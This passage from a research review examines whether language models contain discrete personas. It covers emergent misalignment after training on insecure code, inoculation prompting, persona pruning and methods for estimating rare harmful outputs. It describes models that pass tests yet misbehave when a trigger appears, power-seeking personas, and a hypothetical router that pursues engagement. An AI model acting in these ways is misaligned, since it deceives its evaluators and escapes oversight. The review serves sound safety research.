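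Li and colleagues propose an explanation based on similarity to the training data rather than on characters. Before harmful training, they measured how far the activations for each test prompt were from the average for the training prompts. After training, prompts closer to that average drew more evil answers. The rank correlation between distance and evil answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Prompting the original models to act evil produced no such consistent pattern. When they rewrote training data in another format, for example turning medical advice into Python functions, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%.

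The correlation overstates how well distance predicts single answers, because it compares averages over groups of up to 20 prompts at the layer where the fit was best. Still, misalignment clearly spreads unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could likewise predict alignment scores for individual questions from activations recorded before the harmful training. A defender of the character account could reply that the model has learned to play a character who is malicious mainly when giving advice. That may be right, but such a component would fail the stability condition in the elicitation bounds, which requires it to keep behaving badly when the subject changes.

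Harmful training also affects characters that it doesn't target. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had four models answer a moral questionnaire as each of 100 assigned personas. The share of GPT-4o's answers at either end of the rating scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, compared with 48% after training on secure code. Training that only raised the prior weight of a malicious Assistant should have had little effect here, because the prompt had already specified who was speaking. On average across the models, different personas' answers moved further apart, but each persona also became less consistent when asked the same question again.

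Fine-tuning on secure code also caused most of the loss of consistency, so fine-tuning itself is partly responsible. The remaining difference suggests that harmful training damages the components as well as changing their weights. Accuracy on standard knowledge tests did not detectably fall, so general damage to the model is a less likely explanation.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

The control with educational code suggests a way to prevent emergent misalignment. In inoculation prompting (Wichers et al., 2025; Tan et al., 2025), developers keep the unwanted outputs in the training data but change the prompts to request them. Marks et al. report that a model trained on insecure code does not become broadly misaligned if the user explicitly requests insecure code in each training example.

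The character account predicts this because the request changes what the output reveals about its author. Suppose a helpful programmer leaves a vulnerability in 1% of programs and a malicious programmer does so in 50%. An unrequested vulnerability then multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by 50. If the user has asked for a vulnerability, perhaps for a security course, both programmers might comply 95% of the time, so the odds don't change. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who learns to be a bully if praised for bullying, but learns to act if praised for playing a bully on stage.

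Another explanation doesn't involve characters. When the prompt asks for insecure code, the original model already gives such code a high probability, so training has less to change. What the model does learn may take effect only when the request is present. To test between the two explanations, researchers could put an irrelevant phrase, such as the name of a colour, in every training prompt. The phrase is unrelated to the author's intentions, so on the character account it shouldn't prevent broad misalignment. If the model instead learns to misbehave only when a cue is present, the phrase might prevent broad misalignment as well as a request does.

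Some evidence suggests that cues affect whether a model misbehaves. Domingues and colleagues cite 2026 work by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that some interventions hide misalignment without removing it. After these interventions, the models pass standard tests but still misbehave when the context contains a trigger.

Nadaf's attempt to repeat the educational control is a more direct problem for the character account. At the first step of training, insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers more than identical code with an educational framing. But the difference was only about 7% of the push they shared, and ordinary friendly chat pushed harder than either. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on educational code. The character account predicts the reverse. These rates are low and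 come from one model with 14 billion parameters, so they don't refute the original result, but they do show that changing the stated intent doesn't always protect a model.

### Pruning a model to leave one personality

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, tried to isolate characters by pruning, which means setting some of a network's weights to zero. They fed the model text that fits a persona and recorded how active each input to each layer was. Every weight then received the score

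S = |w| × (average absolute activation of its input).

A mask kept the weights with the highest scores in each row of a layer's weight matrix and removed the others. In the main personality tests, it kept 40% of the weights. Suppose a row has two weights, 0.5 and 0.2, and the mask keeps one. If introverted text gives their inputs average activations of 1 and 2, the scores are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the mask keeps the first weight. If extraverted text gives average activations of 1 and 3, the scores are 0.5 and 0.6, so the mask keeps the second. Ye and colleagues call the method training-free because the remaining weights never change, although it uses sample text to decide which weights to remove.

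For opposed personas, such as one that seeks power and one that rejects it, they also used a contrastive version, which assigns each weight to the persona for which it scores higher. The table shows how often Llama-2-13B chose answers that fit the persona, with the better of two scoring methods for each kind of mask.

| Method | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 41.0% | 44.0% | 58.5% |
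| Ordinary mask | 52.0% | 58.5% | 89.0% |
| Contrastive mask | 56.5% | 66.0% | 96.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 64.0% | 71.0% | 97.5% |

The masks did better than prompting and worse than fine-tuning. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The power-seeking mask scored close to that, which means it barely produced its persona. Masks also improved role-play of characters from television and books. But on all five role-play tests, the prompting baseline has identical scores, to two decimal places, for two different Llama models. This looks like a copying error and makes the role-play comparison with prompting hard to trust.

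Ye and colleagues also made masks for the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types, a popular classification with little scientific support. The better method produced the intended type for 12 of the 16. Most failures involved types that differ in only one of their four letters, such as INFJ and INFP, whose activations had a cosine similarity of 0.99 near the top of the network.

The masks for opposite traits were almost the same. Those for introversion and extraversion differed in only 1.3% of positions on average, and those for judging and perceiving in less than 0.8%. If each personality had its own part of the network, we would expect much larger differences. The masks look more like one common network with small adjustments.

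The results look different under a second measure of overlap, the number of weights kept by both masks divided by the number kept by either. For the related personas of power-seeking and wealth-seeking, this overlap was 24% to 40%, and contrastive pruning reduced it to between 16% and 18%. But two random masks that each keep 40% of the weights would overlap by 25%, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean that the personas are located in particular parts of the network. Contrastive pruning is also designed to separate the masks, so the lower overlap it produces is weak evidence of how the original network was organised.

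Even a mask that works perfectly wouldn't show that the persona was stored in the weights it keeps. We can make a poem by crossing out words in a newspaper, but the poem wasn't in the newspaper until we chose which words to cross out. Pruning similarly creates a new network, and we use the persona's own text to choose which weights to remove. A few dozen examples are enough, which suggests that the model already had much of what it needed, but we could also learn that by prompting it.

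Ye and colleagues tested causation by applying a mask that made Llama-3-8B answer as an INFP, then restoring one layer component at a time. Restoring most attention components made little difference, but restoring one early component moved the answers back towards the model's usual type, ENFJ, on the two scales where the types differ. It also weakened the two preferences that the types share. Pruning that component was therefore necessary for the full effect, but undoing part of any successful change should weaken it, wherever the persona was stored. A better control would be a mask of the same size that Ye and colleagues derived from neutral text, because it would show how much of the change comes from pruning in general.

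They also combined 70% of an introversion mask with 30% of a thinking mask, and the model moved partway towards both traits. This fits the steering evidence that traits can be adjusted separately and by degrees better than it fits the idea of choosing one complete character from a collection.

### Is there anything besides the characters?

A model could contain characters and still do things that don't come from any of them. Marks and colleagues ask how exhaustive the persona selection model is, meaning whether someone who fully understood the Assistant would ever be surprised by what the system does. At one end of the range of views they describe, the network is like an operating system that runs characters and has no goals of its own. At the other end, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and might one day stop.

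The router view falls between these. It holds that post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing characters. For example, a system trained to keep users engaged might learn to change character whenever a user seems bored. Each reply would be in character, and no character would care about engagement, but the system as a whole would still pursue it. Such a model could also switch components mid-text, which the mixture in the elicitation bounds doesn't allow.

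Marks and colleagues describe behaviour that seems to extend beyond the Assistant. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which the user was about to toss a coin to decide the model's task. Heads would mean solving a probability problem, which the model tends to prefer, and tails would mean helping to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it consistently favoured the outcome with the preferred task, while its base model was typically close to even.

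The words were the user's, so a model that kept its characters separate should have had no reason to favour either side of the coin. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences. On the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits have spread to other characters. A third possibility is that the model has learned to tell stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. Marks and colleagues don't think the result settles the matter, but it is evidence against the idea that post-training leaves a pure predictor of text.

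Other complicating evidence comes from behaviour that no plausible person would show. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said that this was incorrect and then that it was correct. Strings of apparent nonsense can make some models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the network's limitations. Similarly, a character in a novel may say that water boils at 50°C because the author does not know better, and this does not make them any less a character.

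This is a reasonable explanation of a slip in arithmetic, but it makes the theory difficult to test. If human-like behaviour supports the theory and strange behaviour is a failed attempt at human-like behaviour, very little can count against it. The theory also allows nonhuman characters, including chatbots and the paperclip-maximising AIs of science fiction, which makes the claim that all behaviour belongs to some character less informative.

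A character account predicts that post-training reuses representations from pre-training, so evidence from inside the network could help test it. Marks and colleagues cite a study by Minder and colleagues in which fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. These features tended to involve behaviour such as refusing requests and responding to false information. But a few features could still matter a great deal, and Marks and colleagues warn that reused features may be easier to interpret with current methods, which would lead to new ones being under-counted.

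The answer may also change as developers use more reinforcement learning. Networks that start from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human examples, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a persona. Marks and colleagues argue that language models will tend to reuse personas because that is easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch, but they expect this argument to weaken if training moves into settings with no human equivalent, such as running hundreds of factories at once. Some critics instead expect training to gradually distort the Assistant until it no longer resembles anyone in the training data. If a model began to seek power, researchers might not be able to tell from its behaviour alone whether the Assistant persona had become ambitious or the ambition had come from outside the persona.

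## What repeated sampling and behavioural tests can measure

Steering, fine-tuning and pruning require access to a model's activations or weights, but anyone who can use a model can collect its outputs. The statistical and behavioural readings are claims about outputs, so a large enough sample should in principle show whether the outputs come from separate characters. In practice, the characters that matter for the elicitation bounds may appear too rarely to be counted. Tests of more common behaviour usually give the same result whether a model has distinct characters or smoothly varying traits.

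### Counting rare texts

Wolf and colleagues estimate log 1/α at 18 to 30, where α is the weight of the unwanted component. At those weights, between one in 66 million and one in about 10.7 trillion unprompted texts would come from that component. A 95% chance of drawing at least one takes about 3/α samples, or 200 million to 32 trillion. At 500 tokens per text, 200 million samples come to 100 billion tokens.

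We would also have to recognise the text when it appeared. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless text in 10,000 would raise 20,000 false alarms among those 200 million texts, which would contain about three real cases. We also learn little from finding nothing, because 10,000 clean samples are still compatible with a weight of one in 3,300.

Wu and Hilton (2024) stated the general problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. If a behaviour's probability is far below 1/n, it will almost never appear in n samples, so those samples can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Any other method has to replace the missing observations with an assumption.

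### Reweighting text from a stand-in

An alternative, called importance sampling, is to sample from a second model that shows the behaviour often and then correct for the difference between the models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) steer a model to give harmful replies more often. They weight each harmful reply by P(reply)/Q(reply), where P is the original model's probability and Q is the steered model's, and count each harmless reply as zero. The average over all sampled replies estimates how often the original model replies harmfully.

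Suppose the steered model gives harmful replies half the time, and each of those replies is 5,000 times less probable under the original model. The original model's estimated rate of harmful replies is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. Drawing 500 samples from the steered model would give about 250 harmful replies to base this estimate on, whereas 500 samples from the original would probably contain none.

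Angell and colleagues tested five open models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it drew 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Importance sampling, which draws replies from a steered version of the model, matched these counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires the model's weights, and the researchers could check it only on behaviour common enough to count. It can greatly underestimate how often the original model answers harmfully if the steered version seldom writes the same harmful replies.

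A rare harmful reply might come from a rare harmful character, or from the ordinary Assistant occasionally failing to refuse. The effect of rewording favours the second explanation. The estimated probability that Phi-4 would reply harmfully to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender was 5 × 10⁻¹². Among 25 rewordings of the question, the highest estimate was 1.5 × 10⁻³, 300 million times higher. If the harm came from a separate character, the new wording would have to supply about 19.5 nats of evidence about who was speaking (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms), more than the lowest of Wolf and colleagues' values for log 1/α. The smaller estimate is uncertain, but a near-synonym seems unlikely to reveal so much about a speaker.

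Likelihood ratios could also measure α itself, if we had the right stand-in. In an exact mixture, every text s satisfies

P(s)/P₋(s) = α + (1 − α) · P₊(s)/P₋(s).

As text drawn from P₋ gets longer, the last term shrinks towards zero and the ratio levels off at α. If α = e⁻²⁴ and each sentence contributes 8 nats, the logarithm of P₋(s)/P(s) is 8 after one sentence, 16 after two, 23.3 after three and 24 from then on. Measuring α this way takes only a few texts, however small α is, because we score texts we already have rather than wait for the model to write them.

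Smoothly varying traits would give a different curve. In the earlier example where each text has its own rate of rudeness, the logarithm for n rude sentences is log(n + 1), which never levels off. It is 2.4 after ten sentences and 4.6 after a hundred.

A good stand-in is hard to find. If the stand-in differs from the true component by half a nat per sentence, the curve keeps rising at that rate, and we can't tell whether the stand-in is poor or the component doesn't exist.

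### Rare prompts instead of rare replies

Wu and Hilton instead studied outputs that are rare because few prompts produce them. They always took the model's most probable token, so each prompt had one fixed reply. They then asked how often a random prompt would make a particular token the most probable. One of their methods records the activations from a set of prompts and splits each into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines every such part with every remainder, so a thousand prompts provide a million artificial activations. The method assumes that the two parts are independent.

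*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested this assumption on transformers with one, two and four layers. The target tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which Wu and Hilton had measured by running about 4.3 billion random prompts. The recombination method overestimated these probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton's other methods, which search for prompts that trigger the token, often found none and returned zero.

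Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If one activation in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on, eight stages reach a probability of 10⁻⁸, and no stage requires estimating a proportion smaller than a tenth. The estimates were less biased but more scattered, and they depend on a fitted formula for how activations are distributed. The lower end of the range for α is still about 10,000 times smaller than the probability of the rarest tokens in the test, and a character is much harder to define than a token.

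*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar staged search without access to the model's internals. The researchers applied it to excessively long replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations. The method requires a probability distribution over prompts, which they construct from another model's token vectors. The estimates varied substantially with the choice of distribution, so they warn against reading them as rates in ordinary use. α does not depend on a prompt distribution, because it describes what the model writes without a prompt.

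### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test set to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a larger set is to elicit a harmful output. They assume that the negative logarithm of this probability falls as a power of the number of prompts, n, and they fit the curve to the ten worst prompts in the test set. For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 elicits a harmful output with probability e⁻¹⁰ (one in 22,000) and the worst in 1,000 with probability e⁻⁵ (one in 150). The negative logarithm halves each time n grows tenfold, so the forecast is 8% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 29% for the worst in 100,000.

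Jones and colleagues tested two Claude models and their base models, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts could be this accurate whether a model has one character or several. In a mixture of characters, a prompt's success depends on the posterior weight it gives the harmful component, and that weight can vary as smoothly from prompt to prompt as a single character's willingness to help. But if only a few unusual prompts bring out a character, the test set may not include them, and the forecast would then miss the character too.

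*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows how much forecasts from repeated sampling can depend on the assumed formula. When a model makes n attempts at each of many problems, and each problem has its own success rate, the success counts determine only the first n moments of the distribution of success rates. The same limit applies to texts of n tokens. With 16 attempts per problem, even an unlimited supply of problems would leave the failure rate after 1,000 attempts uncertain by a factor of between 1.5 and more than 2,600, depending on the model and the set of problems.

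In one of their examples, success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 produce exactly the same distribution of success counts in 64 attempts as a suitable mix of 33 separate rates. The same limit applies to testing whether characters are discrete. If we replace problems with speakers, we could not distinguish a continuum of speakers from 33 types by collecting more 64-answer conversations, and would need longer ones.

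A rare type is much easier to measure if it is far from all the others. In one set of mathematics problems, a single problem had a success rate of 13 in 10,000 and the rest were all above 20%. Making 64 attempts per problem removed almost all of the uncertainty.

### Fitting a hidden variable to a finished model

All of these methods require someone to specify the behaviour in advance. Altabaa and Lafferty instead use training to find the components, which in their case are strategies for solving problems. A router takes a problem and outputs a probability distribution over a hidden variable z, and a generator produces an answer from the problem and z. During training, another network estimates z from the problem and the answer. All three networks start as copies of the model under study, with small trainable additions. Because z is a list of continuous numbers, its values need not form separate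 clusters.

The usual objective adds the generator's loss, −log g(y | x, z), to the KL divergence between the guess at z and the router's distribution. Putting information into z reduces the first term by at most as much as it increases the second. Since the generator can already reproduce the original model's answers without z, using z doesn't lower the objective any further. In Altabaa and Lafferty's experiments, training on this objective preserved the distribution of answers, but z didn't come to represent strategies.

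Their own objective is

R + c · KL(guess ‖ router),

where c is a constant and R is the fraction of the original model's loss that remains once the generator knows z. If z is useless, R averages 1, and if z explains a fifth of the loss, R is 0.8. With a small enough c, information in z now earns more than it costs.

R also gives more weight to tokens on which the original model had a high loss, because these tokens often determine which strategy an answer follows. Suppose the first token of a ten-token answer is an even choice between two strategies, with a loss of 0.69, and each later token has a loss of 0.01. If the weights are proportional to the losses, the first token gets 88% of the weight instead of 10%.

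To test the method, Altabaa and Lafferty trained Qwen2.5 models on solutions that followed known strategies for six kinds of algorithmic task, including sorting and converting numbers between bases. They then fitted z to the models' own answers without giving the method the strategies. The values of z began as one overlapping cloud and separated into regions for different strategies, while the distribution of answers stayed close to the original. A value of z taken from one problem usually produced the same strategy when they reused it on a related problem.

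However, the same region of z could stand for different strategies in different kinds of task. This would be a failure for characters, but not necessarily for strategies, since merge sort, for example, has no counterpart in converting numbers between bases.

Many other factorisations would reproduce the answers equally well. According to Altabaa and Lafferty's theory, the objective selects the one whose z adds the most information about the answer beyond what the problem provides, after a penalty for complexity. It recovers the intended strategies only if they score better than every sufficiently different alternative. They reported each method's best run across several values of c, a choice that would be harder to make if the strategies were unknown.

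The method has been tested only on synthetic tasks whose strategies were distinct from the start. On a chat model whose warmth varied smoothly, the same objective could learn a z that measured warmth, and reusing z would transfer that warmth to other conversations, so successful transfer would not show that the model had separate characters. Gaps between clusters of z values would be better evidence.

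### Repeated questionnaires

Measuring common traits takes far fewer samples, and many researchers have given models personality questionnaires. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) compares 22 models and reports that scores on two standard personality tests hardly changed between runs or when the researchers varied the randomness of sampling. Scores for depression and anxiety changed the most. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.965 between runs.

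Such a high correlation limits how often a second character can appear, because it implies that the variance between runs is at most about 3.6% of the variance between models. If every model sometimes answered a whole run as a character whose score differed from the model's usual score by two between-model standard deviations, that character could account for only about 1% of runs. A single character with slightly noisy answers would give the same correlation, and so would a mixture with a component that accounts for one text in 66 million.

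This calculation assumes that each run is one conversation. If every question starts a new conversation, a mixture samples a character again for each question, and the total over many questions will vary little between repeats even if two characters are equally common. To look for characters, researchers should ask all the questions in one conversation, repeat that conversation several thousand times with the same model, and plot the total from each. Distinct characters would produce separate peaks, while smooth traits would produce one broad peak.

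Results are less stable when the questionnaire changes. *CAPE* (2025) reports that reordering the questions left the profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo almost unchanged but shifted those of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B, especially when questions about the same trait were grouped together. Among newer models, *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that rewording the instructions had little effect on GPT-5.4 and a larger effect on several others. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes, reversed the order of the answer options. Across models, scores from the two orders correlated at 0.93 for multiple-choice answers and 0.73 for open ones, and the average score changed little.

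A high correlation can hide a large shift, because adding the same amount to every answer doesn't change the correlation. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) paraphrased a 62-question political test. Answers to the two versions had correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, but four models' economic scores in English rose by 0.9 to 2.5 points. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that rewording mostly changed how strongly models expressed a value, and seldom changed whether they favoured or opposed it. We would expect this from a trait that varies by degrees, but a mixture of characters could also produce it if the wording changed their weights.

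More seriously, questionnaires often fail to predict what models do. In the study of 25 models, the models' rankings on direct questions were unrelated to their rankings on short scenarios about the same traits, with an average correlation of −0.067. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) assigned personas to models and found that the models' answers about a trait agreed with each other as well as human answers do, but correlated with behaviour at only about 0.06 to 0.07. For sycophancy, agreement between answers and behaviour depended on the model's earlier answers being visible in the same conversation.

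Models' decisions may be steadier than their self-descriptions. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that rewording had a moderate effect on the values that models said they held, but hardly any on their decisions when the prompt gave them a value to follow. This result shows that models follow the instruction consistently, but it doesn't show that they hold the value themselves.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, found that describing a person in more detail in the prompt also made questionnaire scores more stable and easier to tell apart. This fits Kang and colleagues' observation that a short description leaves many possible speakers. But extra detail would narrow the range in the same way whether the possible speakers were a list of characters or points on a continuum.

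### Telling personas apart by style

To be useful, a persona should be recognisable in ordinary writing as well as in questionnaire answers. In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) had models play customers contacting five automated service agents. The eight personas included an anxious inquirer, a frustrated complainer and a vague storyteller. One set of prompts described each persona in general terms, while the other specified how often it should hedge, ask questions, use filler words and so on.

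The researchers measured how similar two conversations were by comparing their short sequences of letters. They then calculated how often two conversations by the same persona were more alike than two by different personas. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is meant to represent chance.

| Model playing the customer | General description | Specified style |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.565 | 0.670 |
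| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.509 | 0.651 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.449 | 0.636 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.517 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (high reasoning) | 0.481 | 0.482 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.417 | 0.414 |

The study's design probably makes these small gaps look smaller than they are. With each agent, every persona went through the same five scenarios once. Two conversations by the same persona therefore always had different scenarios, while a fifth of the pairs by different personas shared one. If a shared scenario always made two conversations more alike than a shared persona did, personas with no differences in style would score 0.40 instead of 0.50. This could explain why several scores are below 0.5. Konnelly and colleagues shuffled the persona labels as a control, but this wouldn't reveal the problem, because after shuffling, conversations with the same label can share a scenario too.

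The chatty customer persona resembled the storyteller, and the anxious customer resembled the technophobe. Personas defined mainly by having no verbal habits, such as the busy multitasker, were barely distinguishable from the rest. Prompts that specified a style scored higher with agents that drew out longer conversations (a correlation of 0.79), but this is weak evidence because there were only five agents.

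Longer text should make separable components easier to tell apart, but it should do the same for two nearby points on a continuum. If one customer hedges in 20% of sentences and another in 25%, a long enough transcript will distinguish them even if the model could play every rate in between. The eight personas were also chosen in advance, so the gaps between them may not come from the model. To test whether the model itself has such gaps, researchers could specify many intermediate rates of hedging and see whether the writing follows them or jumps between a few fixed styles.

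### One belief behind many answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a model's answers to different questions about a case follow from one hidden number. The cases came from screening for kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players try to identify a hidden enemy) and predictions about social science experiments. For each case, the model answered 16 separate prompts, some by giving a probability and others by making a decision under stated costs, betting odds or a probability threshold.

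Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has a degree of belief z between 0 and 1, and that for a yes-or-no decision,

log-odds of acting = a + b · (log-odds of z),

where a and b depend on the prompt. They inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly. They remained accurate for kinds of decision and subject that had played no part in fitting the formula. Weaker models were less predictable, and their decisions changed more when the same choice appeared as a bet.

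This is some of the best evidence that a hidden variable can explain behaviour across instructions, but the variable describes the case rather than the speaker. A model might assign a high probability of kidney disease to one patient and a low probability to another, whether it has one character or many.

Smolin and Wilder also tried two hidden numbers per case and found no detectable improvement. If the model sometimes answered as a cautious character and sometimes as a bold one, the second number might have represented caution. But the 16 prompts were separate, so a model that mixed characters would draw one again for each prompt. This would add noise to the answers without linking them, which a second number per case couldn't capture.

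Another of their experiments kept the context the same across several answers. For each case, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote five independent passages of reasoning and gave several probability estimates after each one. Differences between passages accounted for about half of the variation in estimates for the same case. Predictions were also generally better when the evidence about the model's belief came from the same passage as the answer.

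The reasoning therefore has a lasting effect, as a choice of character would. But the passage is visible text, so later answers can follow from what it says without any hidden choice. The figure of one half also doesn't show whether the beliefs fall into types. If half the passages led to average estimates near 30% and the rest to averages near 70%, the averages would have almost the same variance as if they were spread evenly between 15% and 85%. Five passages per case are too few to tell these patterns apart, but a few hundred for a single case would show whether the averages form two groups.
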